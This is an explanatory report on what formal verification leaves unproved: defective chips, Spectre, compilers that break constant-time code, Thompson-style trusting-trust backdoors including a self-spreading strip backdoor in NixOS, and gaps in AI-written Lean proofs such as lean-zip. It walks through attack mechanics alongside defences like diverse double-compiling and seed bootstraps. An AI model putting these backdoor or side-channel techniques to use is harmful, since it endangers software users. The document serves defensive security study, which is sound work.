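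Operators of large data centers have published estimates of how many of their chips can do this:

| Operator | Chips that silently corrupt data, per million |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | 361 |
| Meta | About 1,000 |
| Google | About 1,000 (318 to 1,857 on individual platforms) |

The Alibaba figure comes from *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a study of over one million processors, as reported in *Outsmarting Silent Data Corruption* by the chip-monitoring company proteanTecs. Meta (2025) contrasts its rate with the rate of bit flips from cosmic rays and similar causes, which it puts at one fault per million devices. The operators use different tests, so the table doesn't show that Alibaba's chips are better.

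*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) gives Google's estimate that about 5,000 chips per million have manufacturing defects that factory tests miss, at least ten times the industry's target. About a fifth of these chips can corrupt data silently. The platform figures are lower bounds because the tests do not find every defective chip.

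On two platforms, the median defective processor produced 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of testing, or about one every 51 days of continuous testing. A short test on a new machine will therefore often miss the defect. On one widely used platform, tests before deployment caught only 12% of the defective machines that Google eventually found. Manufacturers could not reproduce the fault in 36% of the suspect chips that Google returned to them for analysis.

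*ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the difficulty. It reports that a defective processor can give two different answers to the same instruction with the same inputs, depending on what else is happening inside the chip. The team modified ordinary programs to execute instructions twice with the same inputs and compare the results. They ran the programs on more than 3,000 Google servers that were already suspected or known to be defective, and analysed 100 that their tests identified as defective. Because of this selection, 100 in 3,000 is not a failure rate.

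An instruction set model normally treats addition or multiplication as a mathematical function, so the same input always gives the same output. A defective chip can behave like the OCaml function with the hidden counter, whose result depended on state not represented in Rocq. No correction to the definition of multiplication would make the model fit such a chip.

For the same reason, tests that compare a model with a chip one instruction at a time are poor at finding these defects. Only one of the servers that Vavelidou and colleagues analysed reproduced its errors in a single-instruction test. The others needed longer instruction sequences, and sometimes whole programs.

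For one computer, the risk is small compared with that of an ordinary software bug. An operator with 10,000 processors, however, should expect about ten that can corrupt data. The operator can run important calculations on two machines and compare the results, but Mitra and colleagues think this takes too much energy and time for ordinary data-center hardware. Checking results within the program, as Rubrik's encryption did, takes less of both.

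### How a correct chip can leak secrets

A chip with no manufacturing defect can also undermine a proof about secrecy. The best-known example is Spectre, an attack that Paul Kocher and other researchers disclosed in January 2018. It uses speculative execution, in which a processor predicts which way a program will branch and continues on that path.

Suppose a program contains this code, where *A* has 16 elements and an attacker can choose *i*:

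```
if (i < length_of_A)
  y = T[A[i] * 4096];
```

The check prevents the program from reading past the end of *A*, so one can prove the code free of memory errors. The attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker calls the code many times with valid values of *i*, so the processor learns to expect that the check will pass.
2. He clears the length of *A* and the table *T* from the cache, the processor's small, fast memory.
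3. He calls the code with an *i* so large that *A*[*i*] refers to a secret byte elsewhere in memory. Suppose the byte is 83.
4. While the processor waits for the length of *A*, it guesses that the check will pass. It reads the secret byte, and then *T*[83 × 4096], which brings that element of *T* into the cache.
5. The length arrives, the check fails, and the processor discards the results.
6. The attacker measures how long it takes to read each of the 256 possible elements of *T*. Element 83 × 4096 is much faster than the rest, so the secret is 83.

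The processor follows its instruction set throughout. After step 5, the registers and memory contain what they would if the processor had never guessed. Processor proofs usually compare only registers and memory, so a chip could have a complete proof and still be vulnerable to Spectre. Proving the source program correct doesn't rule out the attack either, because the forbidden read never happens in the program's semantics.

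A proof can rule out the attack only if its model includes speculation and records what an attacker can observe through the cache. Programmers can also insert instructions that make the processor wait for the outcome of a check, but this slows the program.

### How a correct compiler can leak secrets

Timing can reveal secrets even without speculative execution. If a program takes different paths depending on a bit of a key, an attacker may be able to infer the bit from the running time. Cryptographers therefore write "constant-time" code, in which branches and the addresses of memory accesses do not depend on secrets.

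Suppose a program has to choose *x* if a secret bit *b* is 1, and *y* if it is 0. A constant-time version avoids an `if` statement:

> *m* = 0 − *b*
> result = (*x* AND *m*) OR (*y* AND NOT *m*)

If *b* is 1, the subtraction wraps around and every bit of *m* is 1, so the result is *x*. If *b* is 0, every bit of *m* is 0, and the result is *y*. The processor executes the same instructions in both cases.

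A compiler may replace this calculation with the equivalent branch "if *b* then *x*, else *y*". The semantic preservation theorem allows this change even though the branch depends on the secret, because the new code computes the right value for every input and the theorem does not cover running time.

In 2024 Antoon Purnal of the cryptography company PQShield showed that the compiler Clang, with certain options, introduced a branch that depended on secret data into the reference code for ML-KEM. An attacker could then recover the secret key by measuring running times. Bhargavan acknowledges that libcrux faces the same general problem. Cryspen relies on careful coding to reduce the risk, but has no proof that the compiled library is free of timing leaks.

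#### Compilers that preserve constant-time code

One remedy is to add observations to the semantics. Write leak(*P*, *k*) for the list of branches taken and memory addresses accessed when program *P* runs with secret *k*, with all public inputs fixed. *P* is constant-time if this list is the same for every *k*. For a source program S and its compiled version C, the compiler must then satisfy:

> if leak(S, *k*₁) = leak(S, *k*₂) for all *k*₁ and *k*₂, then leak(C, *k*₁) = leak(C, *k*₂) for all *k*₁ and *k*₂

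Ordinary semantic preservation compares a run of C with a run of S. The new condition compares two runs of the same program with different secrets. The proof cannot simply require S and C to have identical lists, because a compiler legitimately changes memory accesses, for instance when it moves a variable from a register to the stack. Instead, the compiler's developers can prove that some function *F*, which does not depend on the secret, turns one list into the other:

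> leak(C, *k*) = *F*(leak(S, *k*))

If the lists for S are equal, applying *F* to them gives equal lists for C, so the condition follows.

The developers of Jasmin, a language and verified compiler for cryptography, have used this approach. In 2020 Gilles Barthe, Sandrine Blazy and others proved that a slightly modified CompCert also keeps constant-time code constant-time. They had to change the parts that could introduce leaks, but reused much of CompCert's proof.

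Programmers can also avoid relying on the compiler by proving properties of assembly code. PQShield's *Formally verifying AVX2 rejection sampling for ML-KEM* describes an assembly version of ML-KEM with proofs that it meets its specification and mitigates timing attacks. This version is as fast as unverified code optimized for the same processors, and its developers are preparing it for use in Signal's contact-discovery system.

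All these proofs depend on what the leakage model records. If it records only branches and memory addresses, a program can satisfy the theorem and still leak secrets through division on a processor where division time depends on the operands. The model also doesn't cover Spectre unless it includes the memory accesses that a processor makes during speculative execution.

### The defects by link

| Link or component | Documented defects | Known effect on running programs |
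|---|---|---|
| Specification | Missing rule on duplicate requests in IronFleet; ineffective check in Chapar; two errors each in HACL\* and libcrux's ML-KEM | HACL\*'s developers had to change code; none known in the other cases |
| Proofs and verification tools | False lemma in libcrux; tools that could accept wrong programs in IronFleet | None known |
| Interface code, runtime and operating system | 11 bugs in Verdi and Chapar; C support code in HACL\*; wrappers and substitute code in libcrux | Crashes, lost data, wrong keys |
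| Compiler | Secret-dependent branch in ML-KEM; unspecified defects in seL4's compiler assumptions | Leaked keys in the first case |
| Instruction set model | False axioms about vector instructions in libcrux; unspecified defects in seL4's hardware assumptions | None reported for libcrux |
| Chip | Manufacturing defects | Wrong results |
| Chip that obeys its instruction set | Spectre | Leaked secrets |

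The table cannot be used to calculate failure rates for the software links, because the systems are not a random sample and an audit that finds nothing is less likely to be published. There is also no sensible denominator, since Verdi's eight interface bugs came from a few hundred lines of code, while HACL\*'s two specification errors came from nine years of work on a large library.

People also search unproved code harder, because they expect bugs there. Fonseca and colleagues tested this expectation by spending months on the verified protocols, and it held up. But Symbolic Software's search of libcrux's specifications found errors that had been there since August 2024. Nobody had found them before, perhaps partly because the code was labelled "verified".

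Manufacturing defects are the exception, because the operators tested whole fleets and know how many chips they have. Their figures still include only the defects that the tests could find, and they apply to data-center chips, not to the processors in phones or aircraft.

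## Compiler backdoors and the defences demonstrated against them

In the trusting-trust attack, a backdoor in a compiler binary reinserts itself whenever somebody rebuilds the compiler from clean source. The executable can therefore be malicious even when every source file and every proof is correct.

### How the attack works

Paul Karger and Roger Schell described how an attacker could insert malicious code through a compiler in 1974, in a US Air Force evaluation of the operating system Multics. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, built a prototype and made the attack famous with his 1984 Turing Award lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust". The prototype's code became public only in October 2023.

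Thompson's lecture includes a harmless example of a binary that holds information missing from its source. In C, `\v` stands for character number 11. The first compiler to support `\v` needs the number 11 in its source. Once that compiler has been built, the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with `\v`, and the existing binary will translate it to 11 when it compiles the new source. The number is then no longer in the source, but each new compiler binary gets it from the binary that compiled it.

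A backdoor can survive in the same way. The attacker adds two checks to the compiler. If the program to be compiled is the one that handles logins, the compiler adds code that accepts a secret password. If the program is the compiler itself, it adds both checks to the new binary. After one build, the attacker can delete the malicious source code:

| Build | Compiler source | Binary that compiles it | New binary |
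|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | With the two checks | Clean | Infected |
| 2 | Clean | Infected, from build 1 | Infected |
| 3 and later | Clean | Infected, from the build before | Infected |

To see why reading the source can't reveal the backdoor, write X(*p*) for the file that the binary X produces from source *p*, and let *s* be the compiler's clean source. A clean binary C and an infected binary E satisfy

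> C(*s*) = C
> E(*s*) = E

Both binaries reproduce themselves exactly from the same source text, so rebuilding the compiler and comparing the result with the original doesn't reveal the backdoor. Random tests don't help either, because E and C treat only two programs differently. An expert could find the backdoor in the machine code, but hardly anyone reads a whole compiler in that form.

The attack is hard to sustain because the infected compiler has to detect its own source, which developers keep changing. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, note that a large change could stop the backdoor from spreading, and that it is unclear how long such a backdoor would last in practice because few implementations exist. Known attacks on software builds have used simpler methods. In the SolarWinds compromise,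 malware waited for the compiler to start and then rewrote a source file. A rebuild on a clean machine could have exposed that change, but it would not expose a backdoor in the compiler used for the rebuild.

### Diverse double-compiling

The best-known defence uses a second compiler as a check on the first. Wheeler, in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, traces it to his 2005 paper and his 2009 dissertation. Let A be the suspect binary, *s* its source, and T another compiler for the same language. In the simplest case, where A is supposed to have compiled itself, the method has three steps:

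1. Compile *s* with T, which gives a new compiler X = T(*s*).
2. Compile *s* again with X, which gives Y = X(*s*).
3. Compare Y with A, bit for bit.

X and A normally look nothing alike, because different compilers generate different instructions. T may even produce code for a different type of processor. But if A and T are clean, X and A are two translations of the same source, so they give the same output for the same input. Compiling *s* with A produces A, so compiling *s* with X must also produce A.

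If A is infected and T is clean, X has no backdoor, because *s* doesn't describe one. Y then has none either, and the comparison fails. The remaining cases depend on what is wrong with T:

| | A is clean | A is infected |
|---|---|---|
| T is clean | Match | Mismatch |
| T has the same backdoor as A | Mismatch | Match |
| T has a different backdoor that affects *s* | Mismatch | Mismatch |

An infected compiler passes only if T makes X reproduce exactly the same backdoor. T can contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect this test. The defender has the advantage of choosing T after the attacker has acted, and can use several compilers or write a new one.

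Many compilers were built by a different compiler, called the parent. Wheeler's dissertation covers these too, by using the parent's source in step 1 and the source of the compiler under test in step 2.

The method works under these conditions:

- T has to accept the source in step 1 and compile it correctly. The source must not depend on behavior that the language leaves open, or X and the original might differ for innocent reasons.
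- The compiler that T builds in step 1 must always produce the same file from the same input. Timestamps can violate this, as can random choices, though GCC has an option that fixes the starting value of its random numbers. T itself may produce a different file each time.
- T and A must not share a backdoor.

CompCert's theorem guarantees correct compilation, so CompCert would be a good choice of T for a compiler written in C without undefined behavior. It could not compile current versions of GCC, which need a C++ compiler.

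Wheeler tried the method on a small C compiler, a small Lisp compiler, a deliberately corrupted version of the Lisp compiler, and GCC. It exposed the corrupted compiler and confirmed the other three. The GCC test is the most useful because it shows that the method works on a large industrial compiler, but each later GCC binary needs its own test. Wheeler also formally proves the method correct, so an attacker can defeat it only by violating one of the proof's assumptions.

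A match means that the binary corresponds to its source, so reviewers can read the source instead of the machine code, but the source may still contain bugs or malicious code. In 2016 people discovered that Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015 Update 2 was quietly adding telemetry calls to the programs it compiled. Wheeler notes that his method typically could not detect this kind of addition.

### Growing a compiler from a few hundred bytes

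In a mailing-list thread about the release of Thompson's code, Jeremiah Orians objected that diverse double-compiling requires either a trusted compiler or two compilers that don't share a compromise. Wheeler (2023), in *Blog post about a talk by Ken Thompson*, replied that his dissertation explains how to get such compilers. He added that Orians's approach, bootstrapping from a tiny binary, is an excellent starting point.

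Orians's project, stage0-posix, starts from hex0, a program small enough for a person to check every byte. hex0 reads a text file of hexadecimal digits, skips the comments, and writes the byte that each pair of digits represents. For example, one line of its own source contains the digits 58 and a comment explaining the instruction, and hex0 translates that line into a single byte with the hexadecimal value 58.

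Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes how a Linux distribution, Guix, builds its compilers from this program. The main steps are:

| Program | What it provides |
|---|---|
| hex0 | Translates hexadecimal digits into bytes |
| hex1 and hex2 | Add labels, so programmers need not work out the distance of each jump by hand |
| M0 | Allows names for instructions |
| cc_x86 | Compiles a small part of C |
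| M2-Planet | Compiles a larger part of C |
| Mes | Interprets Scheme and, with a compiler written in Scheme, compiles C |
| TinyCC | Compiles enough of C to build an old version of GCC |
| GCC 2.95.3, later 4.9.4 | Compile ordinary software |

At each step, the existing programs build the next one from readable source. If the chain is complete, no old compiler binary is used, so a backdoor in one cannot spread.

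hex0 can also translate its own source, and the result is identical to the seed. For an ordinary compiler this would prove nothing, since an infected compiler reproduces itself too. But a person can translate hex0's source by hand and compare it with the seed. The defence company Helsing did a thorough audit of a 256-byte version. Helsing's *Trusting trust* breaks it down into 84 bytes of headers and 172 bytes of code, and reports 121 checks without a failure. The auditors also examined the next few programs in the chain and found only minor defects, such as early assemblers that fail silently when an input file is missing. This is the company's own account, but the files are small and public, so anyone can repeat the audit.

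#### How large the seeds are

Guix gives the size of its seed as 357 bytes. stage0-posix has since made the program smaller, according to the release notes in stage0-posix's *Releases*:

| Release of stage0-posix | Seed for 32-bit x86 | Seed for x86-64 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1.6.0 | 357 bytes | 405 bytes |
| 1.6.0 | 256 bytes | 292 bytes |
| 1.7.0 | 190 bytes | 292 bytes |
| 1.8.0 | 181 bytes | 229 bytes |

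Nixpkgs, the package collection behind the distribution NixOS, moved to a stage0 seed in January 2026. The seed's size on x86-64 is usually given as 181 bytes, which is the size of the 32-bit seed. This figure is right if Nixpkgs, like Guix, starts from the 32-bit program on 64-bit machines. That seems likely, because the 256-byte seed that Helsing audited as the root of Nixpkgs was also the 32-bit version.

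#### What else the builds trust

Builds that start from these small seeds also depend on other binaries. Guix still used a 25 MiB binary of Guile, a Scheme interpreter, to run the first builds. That binary is about 73,000 times the size of the seed, though only a tenth of the former size of Guix's initial binaries. The build also ran on an existing Linux kernel.

In NixOS's *Nixpkgs Stdenv* (2026), a developers' chat, one participant listed what Nixpkgs needs besides the seed: the hardware and its firmware, a running Linux kernel, and a program that carries out Nix builds. The compilers for Rust and Go still start from downloaded binaries. An alternative Rust compiler, mrustc, could replace the Rust binary, but it supported only version 1.74, so the developers would have had to build about 20 versions to reach the current one. Relying on the Rust binary affects verified software too, since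 several projects now write their verified code in Rust.

Zakaria (2026) built a C++ toolchain from hex0 and had the build tool, Bazel, check which programs each step executes. The resulting report lists two programs that the build did not produce: the seed and a bash binary. The report covers only what the build steps execute, so it doesn't list Bazel or the kernel.

The kernel can also be removed from the list. According to *stage0 posix* (stage0-posix), a related project, live-bootstrap, starts with its own tiny kernel and so solves the problem down to the firmware. In *GNU Mes' Full Source Bootstrap fixes "Trusting Trust"*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) writes that the developers of Bitcoin's main software have used the Guix approach for over five years, but he does not yet claim a complete fix.

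Maintaining such a chain takes constant work, because ordinary software keeps adding requirements. GCC has needed a C++ compiler since 2013 and the GNU C library has needed Python since 2018, so Guix has to build old versions first. This fails on RISC-V because GCC 2.95.3 doesn't support it, and the first official version that does requires C++. The developers had to add RISC-V support to an older GCC.

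A seed build also requires trusting a large amount of source code. A person can read hex0 in an afternoon but not GCC, and a backdoor written into GCC's source would end up in the compiler that the chain builds.

### A backdoor in strip

A distribution's build runs many programs besides compilers. Malka and colleagues put a self-reproducing backdoor in one of them, strip, which removes debugging information and similar data from executables. Nixpkgs runs strip on almost every program after compiling it, including new copies of strip.

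In their scenario, the attacker can replace one program in the set of binaries from which the distribution starts, but can't change any source code or build instructions. The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. The build compiles a new strip from clean source.
2. The tampered strip processes the new one and adds the backdoor to it.
3. Later builds use the new strip, which infects the next copy and every other suitable program it processes.

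The backdoor is a block of machine code at the end of the file. The tampered strip changes the file's headers so that the operating system runs this block first. When the block finishes, it jumps to the program's normal starting point, so the program behaves as usual. During a build, the backdoor stays inactive in ordinary programs, so it doesn't cause test failures.

Thompson's compiler had to detect its own source code, but the tampered strip only checks its own file name, so changes to the source don't stop it. The attack also works regardless of the language a program was written in, because strip operates on finished executables.

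Malka and colleagues built the complete graphical installer of NixOS this way and had the backdoor print a message whenever an infected program ran. Of the 3,791 programs that a user can start from the command line, 3,790 printed it. The exception was Firefox, whose build instructions turn strip off. No package build or functional test failed. This is strong evidence that such a backdoor can spread through a real distribution, though the researchers did not try to hide the prototype from someone inspecting the files.

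They also looked for other programs that could carry the backdoor. patchelf, which adjusts library paths in finished executables, meets all the conditions. The copying tools cp and install are plausible candidates, because the build uses old copies of them to install new ones.

#### Whether the known defences work against it

Malka and colleagues argue that diverse double-compiling doesn't detect their attack. The tester changes the compiler but uses the same strip program on both files, so both files contain the backdoor and match. Reproducible builds, in which independent people build the same source and compare the results, have the same problem if everyone starts from the same tampered binaries.

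This is correct if the tester changes only the compiler. But the final file is produced by the compiler and then strip, so a careful tester would replace both. If the tester uses a clean strip for one of the two files, only the other contains the backdoor, so the files differ. Wheeler warns that a defender may rely on components that aren't really diverse.

A build that really starts from hex0 blocks the demonstrated attack more simply. It compiles strip from source with tools that also came from the seed, so the tampered copy never runs. The version of Nixpkgs in the experiment started from about 20 prebuilt programs, including strip. The bootstrap that Nixpkgs adopted for x86 machines in January 2026 removes those programs. Malka and colleagues don't claim to have defeated a seed build, and they describe such builds as addressing the problem at its root. An attacker could still tamper with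 the kernel or with the Nix program that runs the build, since both can alter any file, but that would be a different attack.

The attack matters for verified software because strip runs after compilation, where neither CompCert's theorem nor CakeML's applies. A tampered strip can therefore add a backdoor to a correctly compiled program without contradicting either theorem. Checking the finished binary, as the seL4 team did, is a better defence in principle, but the check must cover the entire file. The seL4 proof compares individual functions and assumes that the boot code is correct, so it might miss malicious code that runs before any of those functions.

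### Whether a verified compiler stops the attack

If a compiler has a complete correctness proof, its output cannot contain a secret password that the source program lacks. But the proof is about the compiler as a mathematical function, and people run an executable that some other program produced.

CompCert's proof doesn't stop the trusting-trust attack, because the OCaml compiler builds CompCert's executable. An infected OCaml compiler could check whether it is compiling CompCert and, if so, add a backdoor to the executable. CompCert's theorem would still be true of the function it describes, but the executable would no longer behave like that function.

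Wheeler's general method could help, with the OCaml compiler as the parent compiler. A tester would compile the OCaml compiler's source with an independent OCaml compiler, use the result to compile CompCert's extracted code, and compare the resulting executable with the distributed one. Camlboot may provide a suitable independent compiler. Malka and colleagues mention it as a project that builds OCaml from source with a series of simple implementations and checks the result by diverse compilation. The tester would also need to consider the C compiler and the linker, because OCaml programs include a runtime written in C. CompCert was not among the four compilers Wheeler tested.

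CakeML's developers instead compute their compiler's machine code inside HOL4, so an infected ML compiler has no opportunity to add a backdoor in the usual way. But Poly/ML builds HOL4, and an infected Poly/ML could alter HOL4 in two ways:

- HOL4 could accept a false theorem in which the compiler's machine code contains a backdoor.
- HOL4 could prove the true theorem and then write different bytes to the file.

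HOL4's small kernel guards against bugs in the rest of HOL4, but not against this attack, because Poly/ML compiles the kernel too. The attacker has to know how HOL4 represents CakeML's code, which makes the attack more specialized than Thompson's, but that representation is public. CakeML's method therefore removes one opportunity for the attack but leaves a more difficult one in the prover and the machine that runs it.

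### Replaying the proof on another checker and machine

A sceptic can deal with much of the remaining risk by replaying the proof in a different checker on a different machine. The two checkers should have different source code and be built with different compilers. If Poly/ML had compiled both, a backdoor in it could affect both, and the replay would have the same weakness as diverse double-compiling with two compilers that share a backdoor.

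After the replay, the sceptic has to compare the bytes in the theorem with the bytes in the executable file, preferably on the second machine. This catches an altered file even if the theorem is true. The sceptic should also read the theorem's statement on that machine, because an infected prover could display a different statement from the one it checked.

A successful replay rules out more than Wheeler's diverse double-compiling does. Diverse double-compiling shows that a compiler's binary matches its source, so somebody still has to read the source for malicious code. A correctness theorem also excludes any backdoor in the source that changes what compiled programs do. If CakeML's source contained code that added a secret password to a login program, the compiled program would accept a password that its own source rejects, and the theorem would be false. A sceptic therefore has to read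 only the theorem and the definitions it uses, including CakeML's semantics and the processor model. The theorem doesn't exclude malicious code that affects only behaviour it leaves out. For example, a compiler could make programs leak a key through their running time or stop early with an out-of-memory error.

A skilled attacker may still get a false proof past two checkers. The false Collatz proof got past two, and someone who knows which two a sceptic will use can look for a weakness in each. Wheeler's point about choosing T late also applies to checkers, because someone who planted a backdoor years ago can't know which checker and machine a sceptic will use today.

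Replaying a proof as large as CakeML's also takes a lot of work. Comparing two builds bit for bit is far easier, so it is the more realistic check for most software.

### What software cannot check in the chip

All these checks run on a processor, and a malicious processor could report that two different files match. Repeating the check on processors from different manufacturers makes this much harder, since all of them would have to give the same wrong answer.

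This establishes that the file is right, but the processor may still execute the program incorrectly. A chip can pass every test and misbehave only when a particular sequence of operations occurs. If the sequence is unlikely enough, random tests will miss it, as they miss a well-hidden compiler backdoor.

Researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated such a processor, called A2, in 2016. According to Wheeler, the modification can be as small as a single gate, and one employee at a chip factory could plant it. A proof about the circuit design, like Silver's, would not reveal the modification, because the attacker adds it during manufacture without changing the design.

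Wheeler thinks his method could in principle extend to hardware, but it would need a way to test whether a chip matches its design. This is harder than comparing software files because it means examining the chip's physical structure. He cites an X-ray technique, reported in 2019, that might eventually map an entire chip without damaging it. Even then, the examiner would need the complete design. Chips often contain components from several companies, and Wheeler notes that these companies typically forbid even the chip's designers and manufacturers from obtaining that information.

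## What AI-written verified code leaves unproved

AI agents can now write a program and its proof, but someone still has to decide which steps from source code to running code the proof should cover. In most projects published so far, the proof covers only the source code. The best-studied example is lean-zip, a Lean conversion of zlib with a theorem that decompressing compressed data returns the original.

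### What lean-zip's theorems cover

Ten AI agents built lean-zip with little human guidance. According to de Moura, the AI wrote a readable Lean version, ran zlib's existing test suite on it, and then stated and proved theorems. The theorems cover round trips for DEFLATE compression and for the zlib and gzip formats, which both use it. In February 2026, a faster version and a proof that it equals the readable one were still in progress.

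The package contains much more than this. In *lean-zip*, kim-em describes it as a set of Lean bindings (functions that call existing C libraries) for zlib and Zstandard, with support for tar and ZIP archives. The usage examples call `Zlib.compress`, but the theorem is about `ZlibEncode.compress`. The names suggest that a programmer who copies the examples runs the C library, which the theorem doesn't cover.

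The project also lists two weaknesses that the theorems don't cover. While the program unpacks an archive, another user of the same computer could replace a newly created directory with a link to another location. The functions for data too large to fit in memory don't limit the size of their output, so programs that handle files from untrusted sources have to track that size themselves.

### The fuzzing of lean-zip

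In April 2026 the blogger behind To Proof Maintenance & Beyond! had a Claude agent search lean-zip for bugs. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation, so that evidence of verification would not make the agent give up, and also removed the C bindings. The agent then ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, testing compression and the handling of ZIP, gzip, DEFLATE, tar and compressed tar input. It also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks against zlib.

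The fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times, or about 1,500 times a second, and four inputs crashed it. The agent found no memory fault in the compiled Lean code but found two bugs elsewhere.

The first bug was in the archive parser, which no theorem covers. A ZIP file records the size of each compressed item, and lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory without comparing the recorded size with the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded item size of several exabytes therefore makes the program run out of memory and stop. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the recorded size first.

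The second bug was in Lean's runtime, in the function that allocates byte arrays. An array of *n* bytes needs 24 more for its header, so the function computed 24 + *n*. On a 64-bit computer this sum wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴:

| Bytes requested (*n*) | 24 + *n* as the computer calculates it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29 | The allocation is correct |
| 2⁶⁴ − 25 | 2⁶⁴ − 1 | The allocation fails, because no computer has this much memory |
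| 2⁶⁴ − 24 | 0 | The allocation is far too small |
| 2⁶⁴ − 1 | 23 | The allocation is too small even for the header |

In the last case, the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then reads up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes from the file into them. It stops only when the file ends, so whoever made the file controls how much memory the program overwrites and with what. Only 24 of the 2⁶⁴ possible values of *n* cause the fault. A randomly chosen value would almost never be one of them, but an attacker can write the largest possible number into the size field of a ZIP file.

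The two bugs call for different remedies. For the archive parser, one could prove that it never requests more bytes than the file contains. An ordinary correctness theorem would not be enough, because Lean's logic does not model the memory a function uses. The parser could return the right contents for every valid archive and still try to allocate exabytes for an invalid one. No theorem about lean-zip could have fixed the bug in the runtime, which is part of the trusted computing base of every compiled Lean program. A size check in the parser would have kept this file from triggering that bug, but would have left other Lean programs exposed.

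#### Whether the headline was fair

Some programmers objected that the blog post's title, "Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug", suggests that the proof failed. Both bugs were outside the proved code, as the blogger acknowledges in the post. The blogger answered that users run the whole executable, and that someone who loses money to an attacker won't care that the fault was in the runtime.

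The objection is right about the theorem, which neither bug affects. But Lean's developers had encouraged the broader reading. In a June 2026 talk, they still summarized the project by saying that an AI had "proved the code correct", without mentioning the archive parser or the runtime.

The absence of memory faults in the Lean code is also weaker evidence of the proof's value than it seems. The tools in this experiment mainly detect crashes and memory errors. Lean's types and array checks prevent most memory errors even in programs without theorems, so an unproved Lean version of zlib might have done just as well. Testing the round-trip theorem's practical value would require comparing the decompressed output with the original data.

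#### The repair

Lean's developers fixed the runtime within days. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026), the release notes of 14 April, the faulty request now produces an out-of-memory error, and similar overflows elsewhere in memory allocation should cause a crash instead of corrupting memory. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.28.1* (2026), dated the same day, records the same fix for the previous series.

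The fix adds checks to Lean's runtime but no proof. It also doesn't repair the archive parser, which needs its own check. Compiling lean-zip with an older version of Lean brings the overflow back, and the theorem looks the same with either version.

### A theorem about one table

A smaller project shows how much a strong-looking theorem can leave unproved. ImperialViolet wrote a Zstandard decompressor in Lean and had language models prove properties of one part, the construction of a decoding table.

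The decoder moves through a list of numbered states. Each state has a symbol to output, a number of bits to read, and a base number. The decoder adds the bits to the base to find the next state. In a table with 16 states, the symbol B might have five:

| State | Bits to read | Base | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 to 7 |
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 8 to 11 |
| 8 | 2 | 12 | 12 to 15 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
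| 15 | 1 | 2 | 2 to 3 |

The ranges in the last column cover every state exactly once. An encoder needs this property because it works backwards and must find the one B state that leads to the required next state. The theorem establishes the property for every symbol in every table the function successfully builds. It also establishes that the table has the right size, each symbol has the right number of states, and the next state always exists. Several models could prove all this in about 20 minutes, though they had to rewrite the function in a style that is easier to reason about.

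However, the theorem doesn't specify which contents each state gets. If the function swapped the contents of states 2 and 5, all four properties would still hold, but the decoder would misread files from any standard compressor. ImperialViolet's evidence that the table is the standard one comes from ordinary tests against the three sample tables in the Zstandard standard.

The decompressor was also ten times slower than the usual C program. Such slowness gives programmers a reason to replace verified Lean functions with C functions, which adds more unproved code.

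### Rust functions with AI-written proofs

Many companies would rather keep their existing code than rewrite it in Lean. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) describe an attempt to verify existing Rust code for the Ethereum Foundation. They translated Rust functions into Lean with Aeneas or hax and used two AI provers, Aristotle and Aleph, for some of the proofs.

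Most of the functions come from Plonky3, a library for building systems that run a program and produce a short cryptographic certificate that it ran correctly. Others can check the certificate without rerunning the program. A bug in the library could make the certificates worthless.

#### Two theorems proved by Aleph

One function computes how far to shrink a problem in the next round. It returns the smallest of a fixed cap, the distance from the current size to the final size, and the distance to the next size at which new data arrives, if there is one. With a cap of 4, a current size of 20, a final size of 5 and new data next arriving at size 17, the function returns 3, the smallest of 4, 15 and 3.

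Klaus and colleagues stated six theorems about this function. Aleph proved two of them in February 2026:

- If the function returns a result, the result is no larger than the cap.
- If the function returns a result, the result is no larger than the distance to the final size.

Aleph sensibly began by proving small reusable facts, for example that "if *a* < *b* then *a*, else *b*" is never larger than *b*. It then went through the function one operation at a time, applying these facts.

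Both theorems are weak, though. A function that always returned 0 would satisfy them, and so would one that always failed. As printed, the second theorem also covers only the case in which no new data arrives, although the text describing it omits that restriction. The other four theorems still had `sorry` in place of a proof when the paper appeared in May.

#### What people had to do

A more substantial result concerns the operation called folding, which halves the size of a polynomial. Take the values of a polynomial *f* at *x* and −*x*, and a random number β. Working modulo a prime *p*, the function computes

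> (*f*(*x*) + *f*(−*x*) + β · (*f*(*x*) − *f*(−*x*)) / *x*) / 2

For *f*(*x*) = 3 + 2*x*, *x* = 1, β = 4 and *p* = 13, the two values are 5 and 1, and the result is (6 + 16)/2 = 11. This equals 3 + 2 × 4, so folding has replaced *x* with β and turned the polynomial into a single number. Folding combines the even and odd powers of longer polynomials in the same way.

Klaus and colleagues proved that the Rust version matches the definition of folding in ArkLib, a Lean library of cryptographic definitions. They also proved that none of its 13 arithmetic operations overflows if all inputs are below *p* and *p*² fits into 64 bits. The AI provers did well on routine arithmetic and on following a function through its branches, but they could not connect the Rust code to ArkLib without human direction. People also had to find the loop invariants, the facts that stay true on every repetition of a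 loop, and choose specifications and axioms for outside code.

#### What the pipeline trusts

Klaus and colleagues emphasize that Lean's kernel checks every proof, but the pipeline also relies on Aeneas and hax to translate the Rust code correctly. They cite Symbolic Software's criticism of hax and say they used hax only for simple functions on which they consider it reliable.

The folding theorem is about a hand-written model of the production code. Aeneas could not translate the library's actual function, `fold_matrix`, because it is written for many number types at once, so Klaus and colleagues rewrote its mathematical core as a simpler Rust function. They describe this function as equivalent to the original but give no proof, so a bug in `fold_matrix` could go undetected if the rewrite does not reproduce it.

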